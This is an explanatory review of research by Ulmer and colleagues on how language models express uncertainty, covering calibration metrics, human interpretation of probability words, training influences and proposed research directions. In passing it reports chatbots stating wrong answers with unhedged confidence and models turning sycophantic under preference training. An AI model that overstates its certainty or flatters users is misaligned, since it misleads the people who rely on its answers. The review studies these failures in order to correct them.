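# Anthropomimetic Uncertainty: Dennis Ulmer and Co-authors on How Language Models Express Doubt

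## How people express uncertainty, and what the paper asks of language models

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often word a false answer as firmly as a true one. In March 2025 Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar tested several chatbots for the *Columbia Journalism Review* by giving them excerpts from news articles and asking for details such as the headline, date and publisher. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, but it hedged in only 7.5% of its responses, with phrases such as "it appears", and never declined to answer. The products have changed since then. The problem also extends beyond news citations. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested a wide range of models, datasets and prompting strategies and found that models largely fail to match their wording to their own measurable uncertainty.

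Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, start from the news test and ask what better wording would look like. Dennis Ulmer, Ivan Titov and Christian Hardmeier work in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, at universities in Amsterdam, Edinburgh and Copenhagen. Alexandra Lorson is a linguist at the University of Groningen. They posted the paper in July 2025 and revised it in February 2026, and the ACL Anthology lists the published version in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, volume 14. The paper reviews work in linguistics and psychology, surveys recent computer science, adds some new measurements, and argues for what researchers should build.

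"Anthropomimetic Uncertainty" argues that language models should to some degree imitate how people communicate uncertainty, because users already have some skill at interpreting other people's doubt and will interpret a chatbot's wording the same way. Current methods mostly attach a number or a stock phrase to an answer, which leaves out much of what gives expressions of uncertainty their meaning between people.

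The authors call this principle anthropomimetic uncertainty. The first word comes from robotics and means "human-imitating". In the July 2025 version, they asked for "linguistic authenticity and personalization to the user", which imitating people might achieve, but in the published abstract they require the imitation itself.

### Verbalized uncertainty and calibration

Verbalized uncertainty is a language model's expression of its confidence in words or numbers within its answer. Ulmer and colleagues distinguish two forms, verbal ("I am very certain") and numerical ("the chance of this is 6 in 10"). They use the linguists' term "epistemic marker" for a word or phrase that signals how sure the speaker is, such as "might", "probably" or "certainly". Markers that raise the certainty expressed are called strengtheners, and those that lower it are called weakeners.

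Verbalized uncertainty can work in two ways. In the first, the model only communicates an estimate that was obtained separately. A developer might sample the same question ten times, find that seven answers agree, treat 70% as the confidence, and train the model to write "probably" in such cases. In the second, the model produces the estimate and the wording together. A user asks for an answer and a confidence level, and the model generates "80%" as it would generate any other text. If the stated confidence turns out to be wrong, a researcher who has a separate estimate can find out whether the estimate was bad or the wording misrepresented it. There is no separate score to compare the wording with when the model generates both in one step.

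The usual test for confidence scores is calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level c,

p(correct | confidence c) = c.

Of all the answers to which it attaches 70%, then, 70% should be right. Real models miss this target by varying amounts, and researchers commonly summarize the misses with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort N answers into M groups, or bins, by stated confidence, and compute

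ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|,

where |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, acc(Bₘ) the share of them that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) their average stated confidence. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and gets six right, then ten more at 50% and gets five right. The first bin has a gap of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and the second a gap of zero. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

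A low ECE does not by itself make the scores useful. The same model got eleven of twenty answers right, so it could reach an ECE of zero by attaching 55% to every answer, but this would not help the user tell right answers from wrong ones. The formula also requires numbers, so to score "probably", a researcher must first decide what probability the word stands for. Psychologists have been trying to settle that kind of question since at least the 1960s.

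### What a probability word conveys

Ulmer and colleagues give the example of "possible", which they report people using and interpreting for anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of around 42%. Those figures draw on two studies. Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, asked people what the word means, while van Tiel, Sauerland and Franke (2022), in *Meaning and Use in the Expression of Estimative Probability*, recorded when people use it. Van Tiel and colleagues report that the median answer in the 1990 study was 38.5% and that the middle half of the answers ran from about 17% to 60%. The 89% therefore seems to come from including how speakers use the word as well as how listeners interpret it.

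People also disagree unusually widely about "possible", so its spread is a poor guide to the vocabulary as a whole. Mosteller and Youtz compiled 20 studies of 52 expressions, with participants who included students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly from study to study. "Certain" averaged about 95% and "impossible" about 1%. Adding "very" or a negation moved an expression roughly halfway to the relevant end of the scale, so "very" would raise an expression read as 70% to about 85%. Mosteller and Youtz thought the averages steady enough to suggest a standard code, but named "possible" as an exception because it had distinctly different meanings for different people. Belém, Kelly and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, also take agreement across whole populations as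 established. Individuals can still disagree when averages are steady, so a particular listener may not hear "likely" as the speaker meant it.

Why people use such words as they do is a separate puzzle. On one influential theory each word has a sharp threshold: "it is possible that x" is true whenever the probability of x is above zero, and "there is a good chance that x" is true whenever x is more probable than not. By that definition "possible" is perfectly true of something 95% likely, yet hardly anyone would use it there. van Tiel and colleagues showed 255 people pictures of vases holding 100 red and black marbles and asked them to complete a sentence about drawing a red one, without using numbers. They then compared computer models of how a speaker picks a word. In the models that fitted best, the speaker thinks about the listener:

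P(word | situation) ∝ salience(word) × P(listener infers situation | word)^λ.

Salience is how readily the word comes to mind, and λ is how reliably the speaker picks the most helpful word. The model with sharp thresholds predicted the data badly when the speaker only avoided falsehoods. When the speaker also tried to help the listener, it did about as well as a rival model in which the words had fuzzy meanings. On this account, people avoid "possible" at 95% because "almost certain" is available and more helpful to the listener. A listener who hears "possible" can therefore infer something from the words the speaker didn't choose, provided the speaker chooses among them in a regular way.

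A table that turns each of these words into a percentage misses two things about how people use them. In a lecture, the psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen (2025) described asking people to fill in the amount that it was "possible" to win in a lottery, and 80% wrote $1,000. When he changed "possible" to "almost impossible", they smiled and wrote $1,000 again. Teigen explains this by directionality, meaning that some expressions draw attention to the event happening and others to its not happening, even when the odds are identical. People also use these words differently when the outcome is a matter of degree. In *Dimensions of Uncertainty Communication*, Teigen (2023) describes a test in which batteries last between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. People say that a battery "will" last 1.5 hours, that it "can" last 3.5, and that 2.5 is a "likely" duration, although far fewer than half the batteries may last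 exactly that long.

How people read a probability word also depends on how common the event is. In *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986) tested this in two studies. In one, professional weather forecasters judged statements drawn from medicine. In the other, students judged pairs of forecasts with similar content, where a separate group had rated one event as more probable beforehand. Readings of neutral words such as "possible", and of stronger words, rose steeply with the event's base rate, while readings of low-probability words such as "rarely" moved much less. The students seemed to be taking some kind of average of the word's meaning and what they already expected. If users of a chatbot do the same, they will read "likely" as a higher probability when it describes a common illness than when it describes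 a rare one, even if the model is equally confident in both answers.

### Tact, commitment and credibility

The severity of an outcome also affects how people interpret uncertainty words, and the best-known explanation is politeness. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, asked people in France to imagine their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" develop insomnia soon, and "possibly" deafness. The two conditions were about equally common in the population. Participants rated how well each probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought. In the final sample of 810 people, the best-matching probability averaged 59% for insomnia and 67% for deafness.

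Bonnefon and Villejoubert trace the gap to what sociologists call face, the positive public image that people try to protect for themselves and for others. Bad news threatens that image, so a doctor may say "possibly" to soften a diagnosis that is nearly certain. They also asked participants why the doctor had used the word. For deafness, 60% chose tact over doubt, compared with 17% for insomnia, and those who chose tact gave higher probabilities. Among the 295 people who thought the doctor was expressing real doubt in both sentences, the gap disappeared, with ratings of 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness. These results fit the explanation closely, but participants gave their reasons after their ratings, so some may have chosen "tact" to explain a high number they had already given.

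People often hedge out of tact. Bonnefon and Villejoubert cite a count of American English speech in which 39% of probability terms served to manage face and did not communicate likelihood. Someone who says "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" may have no doubt that you did. Ulmer and colleagues, drawing on Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's politeness theory and on later experiments, report that speakers hedge more towards someone of higher status, such as a manager, teacher or parent. Tactful hedging complicates the design of language models, because a model that copied human hedging in full would also copy hedges that carry no information about whether the answer is right.

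Strengtheners also carry a social risk. A speaker who says "I am sure that the deadline is tomorrow" takes on more responsibility than one who says "I think so", and has more to lose by being wrong. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested this with mock testimony in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes one of their experiments, in which participants compared two witnesses to a car accident. Participants found the confident witness more credible at first, but found the unconfident witness more credible after learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day.

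A follow-up study, *The Benefits of Knowing What You Know* (MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, 2008), found that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom participants believed. They found witnesses more credible when they were well calibrated, meaning sure where they had grounds to be and unsure where they did not. People apparently treat confidence as a sign of knowledge only until they have better evidence. This is encouraging for anyone who wants models to admit doubt, but the participants in these experiments found out about the error. A chatbot user who never checks an answer lacks that information and so still favors the confident speaker.

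*Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, takes a more radical view of such findings. It argues that a stated confidence is testimony rather than measurement, so judging it by calibration alone is a category error. On this view, like a witness, a model should also give reasons and back down when the evidence turns against it. These demands are sensible, but calibration is still necessary, because a user deciding whether to act on "95% sure" needs to know how often such answers are right.

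### Words, numbers and rounding

Numbers seem to avoid the vagueness of words. Studies from the early 1990s by Ido Erev and Brent Cohen, and by Thomas Wallsten and colleagues, found that people prefer to receive uncertainty in numbers but to express it in words. Words are easier to produce and harder to hold against the speaker later.

Ulmer and colleagues report that the preference shifts with the setting, with speakers leaning towards numbers in medicine and intelligence analysis, where a misunderstanding can do serious harm. Their evidence for medicine is a 2020 study by Marie Juanchich and Miroslav Sirota, but its title begins *Most Family Physicians Report Communicating the Risks of Adverse Drug Reactions in Words*, which fits poorly with the claim. Speakers may well favour numbers when misunderstandings are dangerous, but doctors' reported practice looks like a weak example.

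Numbers in conversation are often less exact than they look. People treat multiples of five as round, and a round number usually means "about". Someone who knows the figure is 52 can say 50 without misleading anyone, but saying 52 when the figure is 50 suggests a precision the speaker does not have. Speakers round for simplicity, because the listener needs no more detail, or because they do not know the exact value and want to commit themselves less. Needless precision can also seem pedantic. So "a 65% chance of rain" is usually an approximation, closer in meaning to "fairly likely" than it looks. Ulmer and colleagues warn that the same figure from a machine can imply unwarranted precision, and listeners who are uncomfortable with numbers may misread it anyway.

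### Why a listener's usual checks work less well on a chatbot

The philosopher Paul Grice's 1975 account of conversation helps explain all these habits. He argued that conversation works because speakers cooperate by trying to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear, and listeners interpret them on that assumption. Being truthful includes admitting doubt, so a listener can reasonably take an unhedged statement as a sign that the speaker is fairly sure. An unhedged error therefore does extra harm, because it also leads the listener to trust the false claim more.

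A speaker, however, may care more about persuading listeners than about being right, and may overstate or understate confidence to persuade them. Dan Sperber and colleagues argued in 2010 that listeners protect themselves through epistemic vigilance, a set of checks they make while working out what the speaker means. Listeners start with tentative trust and adjust it according to how reliable the source seems and how plausible the claim is.

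Both checks are much less effective with a chatbot. People judge a human source by what they know of the speaker's motives, expertise, past record and usual way of talking. A language model that confidently states a falsehood sounds like an uncooperative speaker, but Ulmer and colleagues point out that it has no intent to deceive for the listener to detect. Checking plausibility takes background knowledge, and people often consult a chatbot because they lack it.

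Users can still check an answer elsewhere, and published tests like the one on news articles give them a rough idea of how accurate a product has been. But checking takes effort, and a 2025 survey of knowledge workers by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues suggests that people scrutinize a model's output mainly when a mistake would have serious consequences. Otherwise they rely on the wording. This can work quite well with a colleague, because after a few months most people have learned how often that colleague is right when they say they're "fairly sure". They can learn the same about a chatbot only if its "fairly sure" means roughly the same thing from one conversation to the next.

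## What the paper found in research, training data and model answers

Ulmer and colleagues put identical questions to six commercial language models in nine conversational settings to find out whether a chatbot's "fairly sure" means the same thing from one conversation to the next. How the models expressed doubt changed with the setting, and so did how well their wording matched the correctness of their answers. The researchers also looked for causes in the methods used to get models to express doubt and in the text that models learn from, but their evidence on causes is weaker than their evidence that the wording shifts.

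### How researchers get models to express doubt

Ulmer and his co-authors searched preprints and the main conferences and journals in their field for terms such as "verbalized uncertainty" and "confidence elicitation", then selected the relevant papers by hand. The July 2025 version covered 40 papers published since 2022, and the revised version covers 53. In the revised version, 61% of methods use numbers, typically on a scale from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 100. Only 19% use fluent verbalization, which works epistemic markers naturally into the answer. Most of the others attach a single marker or a label from a fixed scale. The shares were almost the same in the July 2025 version, at 61% numerical and 16% fluent.

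Numbers are popular because a program can easily extract "80%" from an answer, and a researcher can score it directly with the expected calibration error (ECE).

Prompting accounts for 78% of the methods. It means asking the model for its confidence, either with the question or in a second message after the answer. Prompting doesn't change the model, so the number is whatever its earlier training makes likely. Many studies have found such numbers poorly calibrated, and not only in English. In 2023 Krause and colleagues checked answers by hand in several languages, including Amharic, German and Hindi, and found that the models expressed high confidence that did not match their accuracy.

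Another 14% use supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model further on example answers that include a separate estimate of its confidence. In an early version, Mielke and colleagues (2022) used a second model to predict how likely a chatbot's answer was to be right. They turned the prediction into a control token, a special symbol that steered the chatbot towards wording that expressed a matching level of confidence.

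Only a few papers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs without showing it the exact words to use. LACIE, a 2024 method by Elias Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, trains a "speaker" model using a "listener" model. The speaker answers each question with varying degrees of confidence, and the listener accepts or rejects each answer based on its wording. The researchers then pair the answers and train the speaker to prefer correct answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected. This discourages both confident errors and hedges that lead the listener to reject a correct answer. Of the three approaches, this one comes closest to the human findings because it judges wording by its effect on a listener.

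The survey supports the complaint that researchers have neglected fluent wording. It cannot show how commercial chatbots learn to hedge, because their developers may use unpublished methods.

### Habits a model could learn from text

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a collection of text. It could pick up habits from this text that have nothing to do with its own uncertainty. For example, if people write "100%" far more often than "83%", a model might favor "100%" when asked for a percentage. Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, who found that some number words appear far more often than others in The Pile, a large public collection of training text.

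Commercial developers do not release their training data, so Ulmer and colleagues counted number words and epistemic markers in public text instead. Their samples were 10,000 news articles, 50,000 Reddit comments, 1,000 scientific papers from the arXiv preprint server and 500 books from Project Gutenberg. The number 100 was exceptionally common in the news articles, often in quotations from people saying they were completely certain. The number 50 was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. The mix of epistemic markers also varied by type of text.

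They then checked whether the markers that are common in these texts are also common in the models' answers to exam questions. They measured this with Kendall's τ, the share of item pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For markers, τ ranged from 0.33 to 0.53, so, ignoring ties, roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of pairs were in the same order in both rankings. For percentages, it ranged from 0.06 to 0.47. The percentage results for the Gutenberg books are especially unreliable, because 79% of whole-number percentages never appear in that sample.

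These correlations do not show that the texts caused the models' habits. Ulmer and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the models trained on these texts. A simpler explanation could be that words such as "may" and "will" are common in almost any English writing, so even two people who had never read the same book would probably show a positive correlation. It would be useful to compare the corpora with people's own answers to the same exam questions. If those matched just as closely, the correlation would be weak evidence about training.

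A direct test would be to change the training text and see whether the model's behavior changes. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2026) describe how to do this in *Rewriting History*. They choose test questions, find the training documents relevant to them, alter those documents, and retrain the model from a saved checkpoint. Their case studies concern factual knowledge and gender bias. Researchers could use the same procedure to replace "100%" with other figures in a model's training data and measure whether its stated confidence changes.

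After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on sample instructions and responses. Ulmer and colleagues counted markers in up to 10,000 examples from each of four public datasets used for this: Aya, Tülu 3, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat. Strengtheners outnumbered weakeners in all but Tülu 3. But most markers were neutral or ambiguous in every dataset except Aya, and the researchers advise some caution.

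The list of markers is another reason for caution. Ulmer and colleagues count "must", "should", "fact", "evidence" and "principle" as strengtheners wherever they occur. "You should preheat the oven" would therefore count as expressing certainty, and datasets full of instructions are bound to contain many such sentences. They also convert the text to lower case before counting, so the month in "8 May 1945" would count as the weakener "may". In the first version, they classed "probable" as a strengthener and "probably" as a weakener. Errors like these could raise or lower the totals, and checking a sample by hand would show by how much.

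### What preference training rewards

Later in training, many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer confident answers, the language model will learn to sound confident.

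Ulmer and colleagues draw on a 2024 study by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, who found that reward models scored plain statements above statements with strengtheners and gave negative scores to statements with weakeners. The language models they tested seldom used epistemic markers, and mostly chose strengtheners when they did. This bias was weaker in models that had not been trained with reward models. In 2025, Leng and colleagues also found that a reward model and a language model trained directly on preference pairs both preferred high-certainty answers. Adding a confident statement to an answer people had rejected could be enough to make the models prefer it.

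This is better evidence of a cause than the word counts, because training is designed to increase the reward. Unlike the word counts, it also explains why chatbots often state errors plainly, without words like "certainly", since these reward models scored plain statements highest. The main uncertainty is how far the results apply to the private reward models behind commercial products.

A 2023 study by Tian and colleagues found that after RLHF, the probabilities a model assigns internally to its words became less well calibrated, but the confidence it stated in numbers became better calibrated. This is compatible with the findings of Zhou and colleagues, despite the apparent conflict, because Tian and colleagues asked models for a number, whereas Zhou and colleagues looked at the words models use in their answers. A model can give a fairly accurate "60%" when asked for its confidence and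 still leave out its doubt when not asked. Most users do not ask for a percentage, so the missing doubt matters more to them.

### The same questions in nine settings

For the main experiment, Ulmer and colleagues asked six models 250 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with known answers. The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Command R+, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Medium. In the neutral setting, the researchers told the model to answer trivia questions as accurately as possible. In the other eight settings, they had it play an employee answering a boss, a student answering a teacher, a citizen answering a monarch, a scientist taking questions at a conference, a suspect under interrogation, a friend, a parent or a child.

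In the neutral setting, most models expressed confidence in either words or numbers, or not at all. In strictly hierarchical settings, such as the audience with the monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty and often combined words with numbers. People also hedge more towards someone of higher status, so the models may have been imitating a human habit. But the prompt required them to choose only one of a percentage, hedging or other markers, or no expression of confidence, so models that combined words with numbers were not following it. Part of the result may therefore reflect how well models follow instructions while playing an elaborate role.

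The authors scored the percentages with ECE and used another measure for the words. They set aside the neutral markers and sorted the remaining answers into four groups:

| | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weakener | a | b |
| Strengthener | c | d |

They then calculated Yule's Y, a measure of association from 1912:

Y = (√(ad) − √(bc)) / (√(ad) + √(bc)).

The wording suits the answer in groups a and d but misleads in groups b and c. Suppose a model produces 30 wrong and 20 right answers with weakeners, and 10 wrong and 40 right answers with strengtheners. Then √(ad) = √1200 ≈ 34.6 and √(bc) = √200 ≈ 14.1, so Y ≈ 20.5 / 48.8 ≈ 0.42. When Y is zero, the markers give no information about whether the answer is right. When Y is negative, answers with strengtheners are wrong more often than answers with weakeners.

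Ulmer and colleagues report that ECE reached 44% and that the models ranged from perfect use of markers to anti-correlation. The extremes of that range are less informative than they look, because if either b or c is zero, Y equals 1 however large the other one is, provided a and d are not zero. For example, if a model uses strengtheners in 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and a weakener in only one answer, Y is 1 when that one answer is wrong and −1 when it is right. A single hedged answer can therefore determine whether the model gets the best or worst possible score, even though its strengtheners appear equally often in right and wrong answers. Models that seldom hedge are the most exposed to this problem.

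ECE has a milder version of the same weakness. If a bin holds only one answer, given at 90% confidence, the gap is 0.1 if the answer is right and 0.9 if it is wrong. When a model gives percentages for only a few of its 250 answers, chance alone can therefore produce a sizable calibration error.

Ulmer and colleagues also describe the results differently in different places. In the main text of both versions, they write that calibration varies drastically across settings. In the appendix to the first version, they wrote that numerical calibration stayed "relatively similar across contexts", with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the main exception, but that calibration for words varied much more, with many cases of anti-correlation. The appendix fits the details better. Scores for percentages seem to have been fairly stable across roles, while scores for words varied widely, partly because Yule's Y is so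 sensitive to small counts.

### Differences between subjects

In a second experiment, the authors gave the same models 100 questions from each of nine subjects in MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The subjects included astronomy, college biology, marketing, international law and world religions. Numerical calibration varied much more in this experiment. The paper's first version describes models that looked well calibrated on high school world history but had errors of around 50% on world religions.

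They point out that some of this variation is to be expected, because the models find some subjects harder than others. If a model attaches "90%" to every answer, its ECE will be low in subjects where it gets nine answers in ten right and high where it gets half of them right. That is still a failure, since the stated confidence should fall on harder questions, but it doesn't show that the model uses "90%" differently from topic to topic. World religions was also one of the two subjects in which the models expressed uncertainty least often, so the largest errors may rest on few answers.

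The models expressed uncertainty most often on questions about international law and moral disputes. That may be appropriate, since people disagree about many of these questions. The result may also reflect the marker list again, because "contested", "controversial" and "principle" count as markers but are ordinary words in law and ethics.

### How much the experiments establish

The role descriptions varied more than just the listener's status. The scientist's part called for precision and evidence, the employee wanted to impress the boss, and the suspect was trying to avoid suspicion. A model that sounds surer as a scientist than as a child may simply be playing its role well. To isolate the effect of status, an experimenter could keep the instructions fixed and change only who is asking. Running each condition several times would also help. The authors used each provider's default settings,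 which normally include some randomness, so even two runs of the same prompt would differ somewhat.

The grading also introduced errors. A response counted as right if it contained the reference answer word for word, if it overlapped with that answer enough, or if a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, judged the two equivalent. In the first version, Ulmer and colleagues acknowledged that this would let some wrong answers through, but considered it acceptable because every model faced the same conditions. However, the conditions differed slightly across settings, since a long, deferential reply to a monarch has more chances to contain the right phrase than a two-word reply to a trivia question.

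None of this undoes the basic finding that models change how they express confidence even when the questions stay the same. Whether a model uses words or numbers is easy to observe and doesn't depend on the grading. The experiments give much less reliable estimates of how much calibration changes, and they provide little evidence of why.

### Later evidence on stated confidence and wording

All six models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and their makers have since released much stronger ones. In the first version, Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yoon and colleagues, who found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, had lower calibration errors than comparable models without reasoning. The errors shrank as the reasoning went on.

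Improving the percentages a model gives does not guarantee that its wording will improve. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that a single direction in models' internal representations governs how uncertain an answer sounds. How uncertain the answers sounded was only moderately correlated with the model's semantic uncertainty, meaning how much its answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. The gap between the two predicted false answers better than semantic uncertainty alone. By adjusting how uncertain the answers sounded, the researchers cut confident errors in short answers by about 30% on average. This is stronger evidence about what controls hedging than any correlation with news articles or books, because the researchers changed the model and observed the effect on its output.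 Liu and colleagues compared models' wording with their measured uncertainty and found existing remedies insufficient.

In 2024, Belém and colleagues tested whether models interpret probability words as people do. They asked ten models to put a number on someone else's uncertainty, based on the words that person had used. Seven gave numbers similar to people's. But whether the statement was true systematically affected the models' numbers, much more than it affected people's. The models' own knowledge seems to have influenced their estimates of what the speaker believed.

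*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, a study at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reached a less favorable result. Using a collection of uncertainty words from psychology and decision science, it reports that the numerical levels models attach to these words differ substantially from people's. It also introduces VOCAL, a method that estimates the numerical level of each word from how often a model is right when it uses that word. If 60% of a model's "very likely" answers are right, "very likely" means roughly 60% when that model uses it.

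Understanding a word and using it reliably are separate skills, so a model could do well on tests of the first and badly on tests of the second. Reliable use matters more to someone reading a chatbot's answer. A developer could use a method like VOCAL to translate a model's "very likely" into a term that people would read correctly, but the translation would work only while the model used the phrase consistently across users and subjects.

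## The proposal, its research agenda and the objections

Ulmer and colleagues argue that language models should "better adhere to human uncertainty communication". In July 2025 they had written "better imitate". They revised the abstract in the opposite direction, toward imitation, replacing authenticity and personalization with "a degree of imitation of human linguistic behaviors".

These wordings describe different goals. Most people accept a norm that speakers should admit doubt when they have it, but they often break it by hedging to please a boss or sounding certain to win an argument. A model that imitated human behavior would pick up these habits, which a model that followed the norm would avoid. The published introduction uses the phrase "norms of human uncertainty communication", and the proposal is much easier to defend if it means following norms.

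### Why imitate people at all

The argument starts from the fact that users, journalists and even AI researchers tend to ascribe human traits, emotions and agency to chatbots because chatbots converse. Ulmer and colleagues think some of this is probably inevitable. If so, users will interpret "I'm fairly sure" from a chatbot roughly as they would from a person, whether or not it means the same thing.

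Training tends to reward confident wording, probably because it looks more helpful to the people who rate answers. Models trained to be helpful are also prone to sycophancy, or agreeing with users too readily. Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sicilia and colleagues in which the user's uncertainty influenced the model's. Ulmer's group worries that an agreeable tone makes users less watchful, when people already struggle to spot wrong answers.

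Ulmer and co-authors conclude that language models should express doubt in ways people already know how to read. They say they do not want measures that make people see models as more human. They assume people will do this to some extent anyway, and want to reduce the harm it does.

The last step is the weakest. Even if users treat chatbots like people, developers could make the interface look less like a conversation or show the model's confidence outside the text. The paper gives no evidence that imitation works better than these alternatives.

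### Consistency, personalization and register

Ulmer and colleagues propose seven research directions. They do not say how to measure progress, but most of the directions suggest a test.

People differ in what they mean by "probably", but each person tends to use such words consistently. Ulmer and colleagues first ask the same of models, which should use similar expressions for similarly likely events, whatever the topic or role. They suggest reinforcement learning, which other researchers have already applied to numerical confidence. A researcher could check for progress by repeating the experiment with nine settings and seeing whether answers with "probably" are right equally often in each.

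A model that always used "unlikely" for 40% would be consistent, but it could still mislead people who take the word to mean 20%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models mostly put probability words in the same order as people do but attach higher numbers to them, and that a model's self-consistency was only loosely related to its accuracy.

The next direction is personalization. People act differently on the same hedged answer, partly because some tolerate more risk than others. Ulmer and colleagues therefore want models to adapt to the user and the problem, for instance by learning from the user's past decisions and considering what the user already knows.

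Suppose a model is 60% confident that a patient's dry cough is a side effect of a blood pressure tablet. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, use "likely" for confidence from 55% to 70%, following a meta-analysis of how people read probability words. To a cautious patient, the model could write: "The tablet is likely to be the cause, but it could well be something else. Keep taking it until you have spoken to your doctor." To a specialist, it could write: "Drug-induced cough, about 60%. Consider asthma and reflux." Both answers report the same estimate but differ in register, detail and advice.

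The example also shows where personalization can go wrong. Suppose the cautious patient would call a doctor if there were a 20% chance of another cause, and a more relaxed patient only at 50%. The chance here is 40%, so the first should call and the second can wait, but both should get the same estimate. If the model also lowered its stated confidence for the cautious patient, it would count that patient's caution twice. Risk tolerance is a good reason to change the advice but not the stated confidence. A better reason to change the wording is that people interpret words differently. If this patient hears "likely" as 80%, the model should pick a weaker word.

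A fair test of personalization would therefore measure whether users understand the model's actual estimate and whether their decisions then fit their own priorities.

The third direction is choosing between words and numbers. Listeners tend to prefer numbers, so Ulmer and colleagues do not assume that words are always better. They think words may be preferable where precision matters less, because a vague word can signal that the estimate itself is vague. They also cite a 2016 study by Løhre and Teigen on the grammar of numerical estimates, which found that "It is 60% certain" sounded more trustworthy and "I am 60% certain" more agreeable and engaging.

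Ulmer and co-authors leave open whether chatbots should round their percentages. Rounding makes good statistical sense when the confidence comes from repeated sampling. If six of ten sampled answers agree, the standard error of that 60% is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or about 15 percentage points. Reporting such an estimate as "63%" would be far too precise.

### Other languages and reasons for doubt

Most research on verbalized uncertainty focuses on English. A model's knowledge and calibration vary from one language to another, and so do the ways of expressing doubt. Ulmer and colleagues want researchers to collect expressions of doubt in many languages, together with the confidence each conveys. They report that such collections are scarce in English and practically non-existent in other languages.

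Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) show in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* how much work it takes to cover one language. They had four models write hedged answers at five levels of confidence, sampled 10,000 of them, and paid online workers to give each answer five confidence ratings from 0 to 100. They then trained a small program to predict the ratings. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 when asked directly.

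But Tao and colleagues kept only ratings close to the average for each confidence level, which left 12,762 of 50,000. Their final test set had 1,622 expressions. Some of the discarded ratings were careless, but others may have come from people who interpret "probably" differently, and a personalized system would need data on those people. The program predicts how a typical reader interprets an expression, which is useful for scoring models but of little use for predicting how a particular user would interpret it.

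Translating an English list would be a poor substitute for collecting new ratings in each language. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* warns that people's interpretations vary across domains and cultures, so a single table of values will not transfer well. Models may also lack the linguistic knowledge they need. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025) tested models on controlled stories in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, using categories from research that compares how languages express certainty. The models' ability to produce suitable expressions was limited and not robust.

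Ulmer and colleagues also want models to explain why they are uncertain. A user who reads "I'm not sure, because two drugs have this name" knows what to check. But a model can give a plausible reason that had no effect on its confidence. An experimenter could test for this by fixing the stated problem, here by specifying the drug, and seeing whether the model's confidence rises.

### Calibration beyond correct answers

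Calibration normally compares a model's confidence with how often it is correct. A different standard, often called faithfulness, compares how confident the model's wording is with how consistent its answers are. If a model gives five different names when asked the same question five times, it should not state any of them as fact.

Eikema and colleagues developed a training method for this. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 factual questions and measured how often the other samples contradicted each answer. They converted the result into one of nine phrases, from "impossible" to "certain", and used a second model to work the phrase into the answer. They then fine-tuned the original model on these hedged answers. The method does not require information about which answers are correct.

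They scored each claim as

faithfulness = 1 − |D − C|,

where D is how certain the claim sounds and C is the model's measured confidence in it. They averaged the scores within bands of confidence and then across the bands, so that 1 is perfect and 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to confidence. OLMo2 13B, an openly available model, scored 0.52 before training and 0.78 afterwards. Simply asking the untrained model to express uncertainty gave 0.58. The gains carried over to two other sets of questions, and accuracy fell by between 0.4 and 3.3 percentage points. A version that produced a number directly scored 0.81, so words were only slightly harder to get right.

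The trained model's answers are still far from human. The method turns a weak best guess into a denial. Asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, the model replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us", where a person would say something like "I don't know, maybe Bryan Elsley." Such denials were common. On the main test set, 34% of the answers used "impossible" and another 20% "almost impossible". The method uses "impossible" for confidence up to 10%, although people read it as about 1%. Eikema and colleagues show that developers can make a model's wording follow its confidence quite closely, but their score does not measure whether a listener would understand the result.

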